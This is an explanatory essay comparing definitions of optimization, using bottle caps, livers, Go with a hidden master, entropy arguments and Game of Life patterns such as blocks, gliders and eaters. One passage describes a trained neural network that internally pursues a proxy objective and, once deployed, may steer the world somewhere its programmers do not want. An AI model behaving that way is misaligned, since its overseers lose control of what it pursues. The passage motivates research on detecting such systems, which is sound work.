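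A more serious objection concerns systems that aim only to keep things as they are. Suppose a highly capable AI guards a chess set and tries to keep the pieces in a particular position for as long as possible. It may lock the door, turn away visitors and brace the table during an earthquake, but once anyone disturbs the pieces, it has no further goal for them and doesn't put them back. The basin is again the same as the target set, so Flint's definition excludes the AI for the same reason it excludes the bottle cap.

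We could include the guard by narrowing the target to states where the pieces are in position and nothing threatens them. A hand reaching for the board then takes the system out of the target set, and the guard brings it back by pushing the hand away. But a similar change would also include the cap. If the target requires the water to be inside and the bottle to be at rest, shaking the bottle takes the system out of the target set. The cap keeps the water in, so the system returns to the target set when the shaking stops.

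The reader who thought of the guard preferred to replace the target set with a utility function. That would remove the requirement on the basin's size, but it wouldn't distinguish the guard from the cap, because both keep a high value from falling.

### A cap that nobody can remove

The guard does differ from the cap in how many threats it can deal with. One of Filan's readers proposed this as the general difference between optimizers and other things, and imagined a superintelligent bottle cap with arms and its own manufacturing equipment. This cap would stay on in every circumstance in which an ordinary one would and in many others, probably even when people were trying hard to remove it.

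Another reader asked how to count and weight the circumstances. At some tasks, a boulder does better than a person in the circumstances that are likely to arise. Suppose the task is to be at a certain spot on a hillside a year from now. Rain, cold and hunger would drive most people away but wouldn't move a boulder. A truck with a winch would move the boulder for good, while a person who had been taken away could walk back. The boulder does better if we weight each circumstance by how often it occurs, but the person does better if we count only attempts to take them away.

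The comparison between the two caps avoids this problem only because the reader stipulated that the superintelligent cap survives everything the ordinary one does. A real cap with motors might come off in a power cut, which wouldn't affect an ordinary cap. We would then have to weight the circumstances here too.

### Whether the liver is the part that optimizes

In the liver example, Flint treats a person trying to make money, together with the rest of the economy, as the system. If someone takes money from the person's account, the person can work longer or find a better job. The system therefore tends toward a high bank balance and recovers from many obstacles. It needs the liver, but Flint says there need not be an answer to whether the liver does the optimizing. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting, or whether the fuel pump really makes a car move.

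Filan replied that his question of whether the liver optimizes his income did have an answer, which is that it doesn't. He thinks the liver optimizes other things, because it performs its tasks reliably and helps keep conditions in the body stable.

We can support Filan's answer by disturbing the two quantities separately. If money disappears from the account, the person responds but the liver carries on as before. The liver does respond to changes in blood sugar, storing sugar when the level rises and releasing it when the level falls. One of Filan's readers suggested a similar criterion, that an optimizer has to sense the state of something, have at least two ways of affecting it, and connect what it senses to what it does so that some quantity tends to increase. The cap senses nothing, and the liver senses the blood but not the bank account.

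Flint's reply is more convincing when the target is steady blood sugar. The liver stores sugar largely in response to insulin, a hormone the pancreas releases, so we may well have to credit the whole loop, rather than either organ, with keeping blood sugar steady.

### A master waiting to take over

The cap and the liver improve a result without optimizing for it. Filan's later *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* describes the reverse case, in which someone optimizes for a result but makes it less likely.

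He adapted it from a debate in moral philosophy. According to the principle of alternative possibilities, a person is morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise (*Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2020). *Frankfurt-Style Cases and the Significance of the First Impression* (2009) retells the counterexample that Frankfurt gave in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969). A man named Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal this. Black waits until Jones is about to decide, and will step in only if Jones is about to choose something else. If Jones decides to do what Black wants, Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but seems just as responsible as if Black had not been there.

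In Filan's version, he is playing Go, a board game in which two players compete for territory. He imagines where moves would lead and plays the ones that make him more likely to win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan starts playing very bad moves or dies. Shin would play better than Filan did, so removing Filan or rearranging his parts at random makes his side more likely to win, but it would be absurd to conclude from this that Filan is optimizing to lose.

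Suppose his side wins this often against a certain opponent:

| | Shin ready to take over | Shin absent |
|---|---|---|
| Filan tries to win | 70% | 60% |
| Filan moves at random | 99% | almost 0% |

When Shin is there, random moves raise the chance of winning from 70 percent to 99 percent, because Shin soon takes over. If we use random moves as the baseline, a win by Filan then scores only −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.01 bits. Without Shin, a win scores very highly. But if Shin only watches, Filan may think the same thoughts and play the same moves as he would without Shin there.

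Frankfurt's cases remain controversial. Alvarez, in *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, argues that they are inconsistent because they require something that could cause a person to perform an action the person can't avoid, which she thinks conflicts with what it means to act. Filan's case doesn't have this problem, because Shin plays the moves himself and never makes Filan do anything.

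### Who deserves credit for the win

Filan thinks Flint's definition handles the Go case well, though perhaps only if Filan's opponent is weaker than he is. If we disturb the game by moving one of Filan's stones, he will change his plans and look for another way to win, and against a weak opponent he will usually find one. Against a very strong opponent he would lose from most positions, so the basin would be small even though he was trying just as hard.

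Moving the stones shows what Filan is trying to do, but Flint's test applies to the whole system, which includes Shin. If Filan moved at random, the system would pass more easily, because Shin would take over and win from almost any position. To find out how much Filan contributes, we need to remove Shin and move the stones again. Filan will still win from many positions, whereas a random player would win from almost none.

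This is another removal counterfactual, with the substitute removed instead of the supposed optimizer. Counting only the games in which Shin never touches a stone doesn't avoid it, because saying that he contributed nothing to those games means saying that they would have gone the same way without him.

A commenter doubted that the counterexample worked. If Filan's only goal is for his side to win, he optimizes poorly by not letting Shin play. If he wants to win by himself or have fun, he may be optimizing well for that. The commenter recognized that this reasoning could justify any behavior, and proposed considering only goals with simple descriptions. Even with that restriction, Filan doesn't know Shin is there, so his failure to hand over the game is a mistake, and we can't infer a different goal from it.

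The commenter illustrated this with Alice, who has spent her life in a room with a button. People outside have given her every possible proof that the button creates nice paintings. Alice likes paintings, so she presses it regularly, but the button destroys them. Someone who inferred her goal from the results would conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

Flint's test gives the same wrong answer if we disturb only the paintings. If someone brings in more paintings, Alice keeps pressing the button and they disappear too. To find out that she would stop, we have to disturb her beliefs by showing her what the button does. The commenter suggested averaging over the worlds in which Alice might find herself, because in most of them a button with so much evidence behind it would create paintings. But this requires probabilities for the worlds. If we use the same probabilities for everybody,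 people with different expectations will look foolish, and if we want to use Alice's own, we first have to find out what they are.

### Breaking the parts one at a time

Flint uses the term *duality* for how clearly a system divides into an engine and an object. The robot with the vase is highly dualistic. Like the robot in the valley, it copes with obstacles, but its internals are fragile.

One reader hoped to use this fragility to identify optimizers, but then thought of a counterexample. A well-built AI would keep working if one of its servers failed or a disk lost some data, so it would be the engine without being fragile. Flint agreed that measuring duality is a poor way to find out whether a system contains an AI.

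Alex Altair, a researcher in agent foundations, has proposed a more systematic way to locate an optimizer. We start from a state that leads to a lot of optimization, change one part of it, run the system again and see how much optimization remains, then repeat this with other parts. If changing a part destroys the optimization, the optimizer is located there. Some systems have no such part. If we destroyed any one square mile of the Earth's surface, living things would spread back into it, so Altair regards evolution as an optimizer without a location.

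But we can also destroy the result by adding something harmful. If we replace an empty region of space with an asteroid heading for the robot, the vase never reaches its place. By Altair's rule, the empty region would belong to the optimizer. He instead calls the absence of asteroids a precondition for success. He hopes to avoid most such cases by changing very small parts one at a time, since it takes many coordinated changes to create a big enough asteroid with the right speed and direction. A more powerful optimizer would also be better at protecting itself.

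But changing one part at a time doesn't work for the Go game. If we remove Filan, Shin wins, and if we remove Shin, Filan still wins 60 percent of the time. Only removing both makes winning almost impossible. We could find such pairs by changing several parts at once, but this also makes it easier to create an asteroid by accident. The liver causes the opposite problem. Damaging it alone ends the income, so Altair's rule would locate part of the money-making optimizer in the liver.

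We can handle the liver better by looking for the parts that redirect the system when we change them. A person usually has the same ambitions after a liver transplant as before, but a change in the brain may lead them to give up business and pursue music with as much determination. The liver and the brain differ here much as the robot's motors and memory do. This rule isn't reliable either, because putting a lamp under a thermostat's sensor changes the temperature of the room even though the lamp isn't part of the thermostat.

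### Adding a part, or changing what its actions do

Rohin Shah's method combines a removal counterfactual with Flint's test. He counts an object as solving a task if adding it to an environment turns that environment into an optimizing system for the task's target set. Adding a cap to a bottle doesn't do this, because the cap doesn't return spilled water to the bottle. But giving a working liver to someone whose own has failed may restore that person as an optimizing system for making money.

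Shah noticed the same problem with accounting software, which together with its user forms an optimizing system for correct accounts. He suggested requiring the system to recover from changes in human behavior as well. If the accountant stops entering the figures, the software won't correct the accounts, and if the owner of the liver stops working, the liver won't earn anything. Shah's method works less well for the Go game. With Shin in the room, the system already tended toward a win before Filan sat down, so adding Filan doesn't turn it into an optimizing system.

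*Discovering Agents* (2022) defines agents as systems that adapt their behavior when the effects of their actions change, and it describes experiments that change those effects. If someone offered a person money for having a damaged liver, the person might start drinking to damage it, but the liver would go on working as before. If the organizers of the Go game announced that the side with less territory would win, Filan would play differently and a random player wouldn't.

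This shows, without sending Shin away, that Filan's moves have an aim. We still have to send Shin away to find out how much the result depends on Filan. The experimenter also has to make sure that the system can learn about the change. If someone rewired Alice's button without her knowing, so that it really created paintings, she would press it just as before.

### Looking inside

Filan would prefer a definition based on a system's internal workings. He can tell that each step of gradient ascent improves its objective a little, so he considers it an optimization algorithm and doesn't have to imagine what would happen without it.

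Filan's reason is partly practical. Programmers may train a neural network to control something, keep the version that earns the most reward, and not know that it chooses its actions by optimizing some other quantity that has so far correlated with the reward. If that correlation breaks down once the network is in use, the network may steer the world somewhere they don't want. Filan would like to detect this by examining the network without running it. Flint's test requires us either to disturb the running system or to work out what it would do if we did.

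*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) addresses this concern with a definition of the kind Filan wants. A system is an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. The bottle cap isn't an optimizer by this definition because it doesn't search, although a person has optimized it. The ball, the thermostat and the liver aren't optimizers either. The chess guard is an optimizer if it searches for plans that keep the pieces in place. Filan is an optimizer when he plays Go, whether or not Shin is behind him.

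But the definition also excludes systems that achieve the same results without a search. A Go program with a stored table of the best reply to every position would win from as many positions as a program that searched, so Flint's test would not distinguish them. How the program finds its moves doesn't matter for predicting which side will win, but it would matter to Filan, because he wants to know what the program might do in circumstances nobody has tried.

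It can also be unclear whether a system represents its objective. The square-root program can find its answer using only the slope, 4x(x² − 2), without calculating the function (x² − 2)² that it minimizes. People may disagree about whether the slope represents the objective well enough.

A reader of Flint's essay also argued for looking inside the system. Switching off a powerful AI is a tiny physical change, but it turns a strong optimizing system into one that does nothing. So we may need to know which part does the optimizing before we can usefully measure the size of a perturbation. The reader preferred to define optimization by the computation a system performs, such as planning toward a goal, although this first attempt at a definition excluded evolution and probably needed broadening.

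Another reader denied that there are any optimizers to find, and said that we see them only where we don't understand the mechanism. The reader argued that bubbles in boiling water move toward lower pressure, grow, divide and disappear, much as bacteria follow sugar, grow, divide and die, but bubbles don't seem alive to us because we know how they work. Filan replied that he completely understands some optimization algorithms and could reproduce them, but they still seem to him to optimize. He later wrote, looking back on the cap and the liver, that as far as he knew nobody had developed a definition that would let people tell by inspecting a controller whether it was an optimizer.

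## Billiard balls, satellites and a warm metal bar

Flint gives two examples of systems that fail the test. The first is a set of billiard balls bouncing around a table. If someone moves one ball a few inches, the balls will probably stop in a very different arrangement. The second is a satellite orbiting the Earth. If someone slightly changes its speed or position, it enters a new orbit and has no tendency to return to the old one. Neither system has a mind or a controller, so the test result depends only on the law of motion and the states we choose as the target.

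### Balls at rest

Collisions quickly magnify a small nudge. A billiard ball is about 57 millimeters across. Suppose the balls travel 50 centimeters between collisions, and we shift one of them sideways by a tenth of a millimeter. If its next collision is nearly head-on, it hits the other ball at a slightly different point, which turns that ball's path by about 0.1/57 of a radian. After 50 centimeters, that ball is almost 0.9 millimeters off course. The next collision increases the error to about 8 millimeters, and the one after that to almost 7 centimeters. This is more than the width of a ball, so the next collision may not happen.

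One of Flint's readers proposed a different target, in which all the balls are at rest. Friction brings the table to this target from almost any start, and does so again if someone hits a ball. Flint agreed that in this sense the table is an optimizing system, like a ball rolling down a hill.

If we ignore spin, each ball needs two numbers for its position and two for its velocity, so 16 balls need 64. The new target sets the 32 velocity numbers to zero and leaves the 32 position numbers free. Flint writes that the table isn't robust in any dimension, but this is true only of the position dimensions.

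Another reader suggested the target "all balls in the pockets". If the table had no friction and collisions lost no energy, the balls would keep moving until each one fell into a pocket, unless some got stuck in a repeating path. The reader concluded that a real table also tends toward this target, and that friction is a perturbation that often stops it from getting there. But friction constantly slows the balls, so it is part of the law of motion, not a perturbation. The balls usually stop before they reach a pocket, so the table fails the test for this target.

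### A satellite in a new orbit

A small nudge to a satellite changes its orbit slightly, and the change stays small. Suppose a satellite is in a circular orbit 7,000 kilometers from the Earth's center and we increase its speed by 1 percent. Its new orbit is an ellipse that rises about 290 kilometers higher on the far side and takes about 3 percent longer. If nothing else acts on the satellite, it follows this ellipse forever.

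Flint mentions that a good mathematical model should be continuous, meaning that a small enough change at the start makes only a small change later. He says continuity is related to robustness but not equivalent to it. The satellite shows the difference, since a small disturbance changes its orbit only slightly, but the orbit never changes back.

Later in the essay, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, which contradicts his earlier verdict. A limit cycle that can serve as a target set is a loop of states that nearby trajectories approach. The thermostat's furnace cycle is one, because the house returns to it after someone cools the room. An ideal orbit is also a loop, but it lies among countless others, and a satellite pushed onto one of these stays there, so the earlier verdict is right.

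Real satellites in low orbits lose energy to the thin air. A critic of the essay noted that, from a wide range of orbits, such a satellite tends toward another target, a scorched wreck on the ground. A satellite with thrusters and a controller can instead return to its original orbit after a nudge. The critic found it curious that drag helps the system reach the ground and hinders its return to orbit, while the thrusters do the reverse. We therefore have to decide whether the thrusters belong to the system before we run the test.

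### The metal bar and the universe

Suppose someone heats one end of a metal bar and wraps the bar in insulation. Heat flows from the hot end to the cold end until the temperature is the same throughout. In a copper bar 1 meter long, the temperature difference between the ends shrinks by a factor of e about every 15 minutes. One reader of Flint's essay asked whether the bar is an optimizer. Its target set contains the states of uniform temperature, and its basin contains every distribution of heat that doesn't vaporize it. The bar even seems more robust than an AI, since it still conducts heat after losing a tiny piece, while the same loss could disable the AI's computer.

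If we heat one end of the insulated bar again, it returns to a uniform temperature, but a higher one than before, much as the billiard balls come to rest again in new places.

If the bar is an optimizing system, perhaps every closed system is. *Entropy* measures how many arrangements of a system's atoms fit its large-scale description, and it tends to increase in a closed system (the second law of thermodynamics). Flint considers whether the universe is therefore an optimizing system whose target is maximum entropy. He answers that it is at most an extremely weak one, because nearly all possible arrangements of its matter are close to a uniform gas, so the target fills almost the entire basin.

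The calculation is easier for a small box of 100 gas molecules, where we record only which half of the box each one is in. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible records, and about 96.5 percent of them have between 40 and 60 molecules on the left. If this roughly even spread is the target, a random record has a 96.5 percent chance of being in it, so reaching it scores −log₂ 0.965, or about 0.05 bits.

The critic who discussed the satellite disagreed with Flint about the universe. On this view, a system that gets nearly everything in its basin into the target is a strong optimizer, whatever the target's size. The gas reaches the even spread very reliably, but we would expect to find it there even if its motion shuffled the molecules at random, so its reliability is poor evidence that the motion favors that target.

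But Flint's answer depends on how we count. The reader who proposed the metal bar preferred to count large-scale states, because these are what people care about. The number of molecules on the left can be anything from 0 to 100, which gives 101 large-scale states, and 21 of them are in the target. Reaching the target then scores about 2.3 bits. By this count, the universe is an extremely powerful optimizer that takes almost forever to reach its target.

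Counting exact arrangements is also a problem for Flint's example of a ball in a valley. When a 100-gram ball descends 1 meter and stops, about 1 joule of energy turns into heat. At room temperature, this multiplies the number of exact arrangements of the atoms by about 2 to the power of 3.5 × 10²⁰. Restricting the ball to the lowest meter of a 64-meter valley divides the number of places it can be by only 64, or 2⁶. So almost all states with the same total energy have the ball at the bottom and the energy spread as heat.

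Flint excludes the universe because the universe's target fills almost the entire basin, but by the same count he would have to exclude the ball. If we instead describe the ball by its position and velocity, we can also describe the bar by its temperatures, and both qualify as optimizing systems. Flint can't consistently use one kind of description for the ball and the other for the bar.

### Why a closed system never converges

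This objection can be proved with *Liouville's theorem*, a result in classical mechanics. The theorem states that if every state in any set of exact states of a closed, frictionless system runs for the same length of time, the resulting states fill exactly the same volume as the original set. The volume is measured in the space of all positions and momenta, and for an object of mass 1, momentum equals velocity.

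A ball of mass 1 moves along a straight track without friction. It starts somewhere between 0 and 1 meter along the track, at a speed between 1 and 2 meters per second. If we plot position against speed, the possible states fill a square with an area of 1. One second later, the ball may be anywhere from 1 to 3 meters along the track, and the square has become a slanted strip. The strip's area is still 1, because the possible positions for any given speed still span only 1 meter.

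Suppose friction slows the ball in proportion to its speed, by 10 percent per second. The area then shrinks by a factor of e every 10 seconds, and after a minute it is about 1/400 of its original size. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the equation for friction leaves out the atoms in the track. If we include them, the set of possible states spreads out in the atoms' variables by as much as it shrinks in the ball's.

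Suppose that at some later time, every trajectory that started in a basin B of finite volume is in its target set T. By the theorem, the states reached from B have the same volume as B. They all lie inside T, so T must be at least as large as B. Flint's definition requires T to be smaller than B, so no closed system of this kind can meet it if we count exact states, even though Flint asks for physically closed systems.

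In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C reaches the same conclusion from the reversibility of physical laws. If we can in principle run the laws backward from any exact state, two different states can never lead to the same one.

The mathematics of dynamical systems doesn't have this restriction. According to *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)*, an online notebook page, the rule must give a next state for every state but may give the same one for two different states. The loop that always sets a 64-bit variable to 0 follows such a rule. But the computer running the loop is physical, so some trace of the old value must survive elsewhere, usually as heat. At room temperature, erasing 64 random bits releases at least 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

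### Where the differences go

Part of a closed system can still converge if the differences between its starting states end up in another part. Daniel C describes three ways an agent can make this happen, including releasing heat into its surroundings and moving the differences into its own memory, as in the Maxwell's demon thought experiment.

The demon controls a small door between the two halves of a box of gas. It lets molecules pass from left to right but not from right to left, until they are all on the right. The gas then holds no record of which half each molecule started in. Since the laws of physics are reversible, that information must be in the demon's memory. With 100 molecules, the gas goes from 2¹⁰⁰ possible left-right arrangements to one, while the demon's memory goes from one blank state to 2¹⁰⁰ possible states.

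The third way uses information the agent already has. Suppose a robot's goal is to have a coin show heads, and it has a note of which side is up. The robot turns the coin over if the note reads "tails" and otherwise leaves it alone.

| Note | Coin before | Coin after |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | Heads |
| Tails | Tails | Heads |
| Heads | Tails | Tails |
| Tails | Heads | Tails |

In the first two rows, the note is correct and the coin ends showing heads. The coin goes from two possible states to one, but the note still differs between the two cases, so entropy doesn't have to increase anywhere. In the last two rows, someone has turned the coin over since the robot wrote the note, and the robot leaves it showing tails.

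So this third method works only if nobody disturbs the coin after the robot writes the note. To pass Flint's test, the robot has to look again after each perturbation. If the coin is equally likely to be heads or tails, each look uses one bit of memory. A robot with 1,000 blank bits can do this 1,000 times before it has to erase some of them, which gives off heat. A system that recovers from an endless series of random disturbances therefore has to move the differences they make into its surroundings.

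In *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, Samengo (2017) argues that whether we see a goal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. When Maxwell's demon sorts a gas, the gas seems to have the goal of shrinking into one half of the box. If we include the demon's memory in the system, the entropy stays constant and the goal disappears. Samengo compares this to metabolism, in which an animal takes in orderly glucose and oxygen and gives off carbon dioxide, water and heat, whose molecules can be arranged in many more ways. Similarly, we say a plant grows because we count the part that grows every spring and leave out what it drops every autumn.

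Samengo holds that we can ascribe a goal to any subsystem whose entropy decreases. This includes a hot rock cooling in the air, which loses entropy even though the rock and air together gain it. When a reader of Flint's essay asked about such a rock, Flint answered that we must look at the whole system. But if we look at the whole system down to its atoms, the ball in the valley no longer converges either. Samengo accepts the broad definition and adds that people ascribe purpose only where the source of order is hidden or too hard to track. If the demon worked only on weekdays, we would predict the gas's behavior better by including the demon than by ascribing to the gas a goal of shrinking.

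Daniel C tries to make entropy less dependent on the observer by measuring it by the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the state. If the molecules start on the left and right alternately, a short program can print the whole record, so the demon can store the record in far fewer than 100 bits. The choice of programming language makes little difference in realistic cases. But we still have to decide which variables to describe and which of them belong to the gas or the demon, so this measure doesn't answer Samengo's point about boundaries.

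### A mushroom, a power source and a time limit

The reader who raised the entropy objection illustrated it with a mushroom growing in a sealed box of soil, air and fungal spores. A growing mushroom seems as good an example of optimization as a growing tree. But the box is closed, so its entropy increases. Its atoms can form the mushroom, with the heat and gases given off, in more ways than they could form the original soil and spores, so if we count exact arrangements, the system has moved to a larger set of states. The reader saw no rigorous way to choose another count that would match our sense that a mushroom is more special than dirt.

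Flint recognizes a related problem. In a sealed box, any power source eventually runs out and the contents break down into a uniform gas, so in that sense there are no optimizing systems. He doesn't consider the problem serious, because we say that a thermostat keeps a house warm without adding that the house will one day decay. *Defining optimization* makes a similar point about *ergodic* systems, where optimization can only be temporary because trajectories eventually spread over the whole state space.

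Flint suggests two repairs. We can require the system to tend toward its target only up to some time T, or we can assume that an outside source powers the system.

The time limit deals with eventual decay, but the result then depends on T. A satellite without thrusters at an altitude of 400 kilometers stays close to its orbit for a day but falls and is destroyed within a few years. The time limit also doesn't answer the argument from Liouville's theorem, because phase-space volume doesn't shrink over any period, however short.

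The power source answers only half of that argument. Another reader pointed out that the system also needs an *entropy sink*, somewhere outside itself to send its disorder. If the system narrows its own state by some number of bits, the sink must absorb at least that many.

The house with the thermostat shows why power alone isn't enough. If its walls let no heat through, the furnace can still bring a cooled room back to 20 °C, but a room warmed to 25 °C stays there because the heat can't leave. With the fixed 4-kilowatt heater, the sealed room never settles and gets 1 °C warmer every 42 minutes. The original house could cool back down because it lost heat to the cold air outside, which was its sink.

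I would therefore drop Flint's requirement that the system be closed but keep its purpose, which was to avoid studying an object apart from whatever is optimizing it. The thermostat, the furnace and the room can all be inside the system while heat flows out through the walls. The mushroom then counts as an optimizing system if we describe it by its size and shape and let the box lose heat. But a hot rock cooling in the air also counts, as a weak case like the ball in the valley.

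### Goals without a target set

Some goals have no set of states at which the system has finished. One reader imagined a person who wants to travel as fast as possible and will try to go faster whatever speed they reach. Flint noticed the same thing about a person trying to make money, whose bank balance has no upper limit.

If we count every state above a threshold, such as 200 kilometers per hour, as the target, then someone who slows from 400 to 250 is still inside the target set, and the test doesn't detect their effort to get back to 400. The person passes a separate test for each threshold they can reach, but none of these tests captures the goal on its own.

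The same reader asked whether adding a big black hole to the middle of a galaxy makes the galaxy a system that optimizes for a really big black hole. The answer depends on the threshold for "really big". The black hole grows whenever something falls in, so the system can easily reach a target slightly above the black hole's present mass. It is much less likely to produce a black hole containing most of the galaxy. The black hole at the center of the Milky Way has a mass of about 4 million suns, while the galaxy has at least 100 billion stars. Most of those stars orbit far from the black hole without falling in.

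The reader's solution was to replace the target set with a utility function and keep the perturbations. A system would then optimize if its utility tended to rise from a wide range of states, and to rise again after a perturbation lowered it. A review posted below *The ground of optimization* also favors utility functions for describing agents, because a target set only divides states into good and bad. A target set is the special case in which utility is 1 inside the set and 0 outside.

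The perturbations still matter under this definition. Another reader asked whether a spaceship leaving Earth optimizes for its distance from Earth. A ship coasting with its engines off keeps getting farther away, but if we reverse its velocity, it comes back toward Earth. A ship whose pilot wants to get away turns around again.

Utility functions also bring back the problem of counting. If utility is the same in every state, a rock lying in a box always has the highest possible utility while doing nothing. If utility is entropy, every closed system tends to increase it. Discussing these cases, Flint suggested that a ranking would need some measure of how tightly it constrains the system compared with the size of the basin. We could take the fraction of states that are at least as good as the one the system reaches, and use its negative base-2 logarithm as a score in bits. The rock then scores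 zero, because every state is equally good. For the box of gas, if we rank states by how evenly the molecules are spread, reaching a split of 40 to 60 or better scores 0.05 bits when we count exact records and 2.3 bits when we count only the number of molecules on the left.

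## Patterns in Conway's Game of Life and related artificial worlds

In John Conway's Game of Life, two different exact states can lead to the same state, which never happens in a closed physical system. The world is an endless grid of square cells, each live or dead and each with eight neighbors. At every step, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbors comes alive, a live cell with two or three live neighbors stays alive, and every other cell dies or stays dead. Gardner (1970), in *The Game of Life, Part I*, points out that a single live cell, or any pair, vanishes at the first step. So a board with one live cell and an empty board have the same future, and an observer who sees only that future can't tell which was the starting board.

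### Placing a pattern in a context

In *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life*, Krakovna and Kumar (2021) used this world to make Flint's idea precise. Life is deterministic, and its rules treat every cell alike, so they don't distinguish an agent from its environment. Asking what an agent would do somewhere else therefore has no meaning until someone specifies which cells are the agent and how to move them.

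A *pattern* is a complete state of the board, which we can write as a function p(i, j) that is true where the cell is live. The agent and its environment are both patterns. The agent has only finitely many live cells, and the pattern that serves as its environment is the *context*, c. A third pattern, the *mask* m, marks the hole in the context where the agent goes. *Instantiation* puts the agent into the hole:

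c_m(p)(i, j) = p(i, j) if m(i, j) is true, and c(i, j) otherwise.

The hole consists of the agent's live cells and every cell that touches them, unless someone chooses another mask. The result is an ordinary board state, and the rules determine what happens next.

A *property* P is a set of states, such as all boards that contain only a certain pattern. A run *achieves* P if its state is in P at some step. A pattern p is *robust* for P within a set of contexts C if, for every context c in C, the run that starts from c(p) achieves P. The contexts replace Flint's perturbations, and the property replaces the target set.

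If we keep the pattern p and the property P fixed, the *basin of attraction* is the largest set of contexts within which p is robust for P. This basin contains surroundings for one pattern, whereas Flint's contains whole states. If we instead keep p and the set of contexts C fixed, the *minimal property* is the smallest P for which p is robust within C. Krakovna and Kumar relate the minimal property to the goal a system appears to have, judging by its behavior in a certain set of situations.

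"Achieves" is a weak requirement, because a run that passes through P once and never returns still achieves it. So any pattern is robust, in every context, for the property that contains all of its starting states. Krakovna and Kumar mention a stricter version in which the run must *fix* P, meaning that it stays in P from some step onward. The two versions agree if no run can leave P.

The definition is also all or nothing, because a pattern must recover in every context in C to satisfy it. A pattern that recovers in 99 contexts out of 100 fails, just like one that never recovers, unless we remove the bad context or assign probabilities to the contexts.

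Altair searches a whole state for the agent, the part that does the optimizing, but instantiation needs an agent that someone has already picked out. Instantiation can also produce the world without the agent if we put dead cells in the hole where the agent would go. We could fill the hole with another pattern, so the removal counterfactual still requires choosing a substitute.

### Every single-cell change to a block

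The *block* is a square of four live cells. Each has three live neighbors, so the block never changes. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to Flint's bottle cap, because it stays in place but doesn't bring about anything more specific than its own existence. One reader noted that it recovers if one of its cells is killed, but not if a live cell is added next to it. We can work out the result of every single-cell change by hand.

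| Cell that someone flips | Number of such cells | What the board settles into |
|---|---|---|
| One of the block's own cells | 4 | The block |
| A cell touching one of its sides | 8 | Nothing |
| A cell touching one of its corners | 4 | A boat (5 live cells) |
| A cell straight out from a side, with one cell between | 8 | A beehive (6 live cells) |
| A cell next to one of those, just past the end of the side | 8 | Nothing |
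| Any other cell | All the rest | The block |

Twenty-eight flips therefore do lasting damage. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025), in *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, study a version of Life in which single cells very occasionally flip at random. They get the same total, including four flips that lead to the boat and eight that lead to the beehive. By their count, any of 25 flips will turn a blinker, a row of three live cells that keeps rotating by a quarter turn, into something else. Any of 52 flips will do the same to the eight-cell pond.

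The recovery rate these counts give depends on where the flips may happen. If every cell in a 4 × 4 square around the block is equally likely to flip, the block recovers 25 percent of the time. The rate rises to 72 percent in a 10 × 10 square and 99.72 percent in a 100 × 100 square, because most flips are too far away to affect the block.

Krakovna and Kumar first listed the empty board as an optimizing system because it becomes empty again after someone adds a single live cell. They withdrew the example as uninteresting after realizing that every finite pattern passes the same test if the extra cell is far enough away.

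One reader thought the original verdict was fine because if two planets 20 light-years away are about to collide, the universe tends toward that collision whatever people do on Earth, and is an optimizing system in that respect. The reader proposed treating the planets and the Earth as two independent systems, at least until something from one can reach the other. For the block, we could then count only flips within the 6 × 6 square that contains all the harmful cells. The block recovers from 8 of those 36 flips, or 22 percent.

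Whether a pattern is robust depends on the mask as well as the contexts. The usual mask for a block is a 4 × 4 square, which overwrites anything the context has in the 12 cells touching the block, so only 16 of the 28 harmful cells can be live at the start. If we make the mask one cell wider on each side, it covers all 28, and the block is then robust within the set of all contexts with a single live cell.

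### Gliders and eaters

A *glider* is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to a satellite, because neither returns to its old path after a disturbance redirects it.

Disturbing a glider usually destroys it. Beer (2014), in *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*, tested all 2²⁴ (about 16.8 million) ways of setting the 24 cells immediately around a glider. A moving glider alternates between two shapes, ignoring rotations and reflections. The glider was destroyed by 99.57 percent of the settings in one shape and 99.87 percent in the other. Some of the remaining settings had no effect, while others left a glider facing a different way.

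Most of these settings are severe disturbances, with about half of the surrounding cells live. Only 24 of the 16.8 million contain a single live cell. The glider does much better under single flips, and by Vidunas and Vaicekauskas's count it is about as fragile as the block. On average, 32 flips turn it into something other than a glider.

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul (2024) added the next layer of cells, whose states help determine whether a glider can form in its new position. Of all the arrangements with a glider in the middle, about 1 in 786 still has a glider after the next step.

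An *eater* is an unchanging pattern that can absorb a glider and return to its original shape. Krakovna and Kumar compare it to the ball in the valley. The target is the board that contains only the eater. They also imagine a mobile eater that looks for other patterns to consume, which would correspond to the ball with a robot.

Krakovna and Kumar originally wrote that an eater copes with any spaceship (a pattern that moves across the board) heading toward it. A reader replied that it copes only with gliders on one particular diagonal. Krakovna and Kumar changed "spaceships" to "gliders", which is still too broad unless "toward the eater" means along that diagonal. The reader also objected that these contexts aren't the whole basin, since many patterns, such as a lone cell in a distant corner, die out without any help from the eater.

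According to another reader, another eater, called Eater 2, absorbs gliders on four adjacent diagonals. A slanting wall of eaters could protect a wider front, but it would fail if two gliders arrived too close together on the same diagonal.

The eater shows why counting the states in a basin can mislead. Suppose C contains 100 contexts, each with one glider on the right diagonal at a different distance. All 100 end with the eater alone, so the basin looks a hundred times larger than the target. But a glider 100 cells away will later be 99 cells away, so the contexts are all stages of the same flight. Adding gliders that start farther away would enlarge the basin without making the eater better at absorbing them. Eater 2 is better evidence of convergence because it brings four flights that would otherwise stay separate to the same end state.

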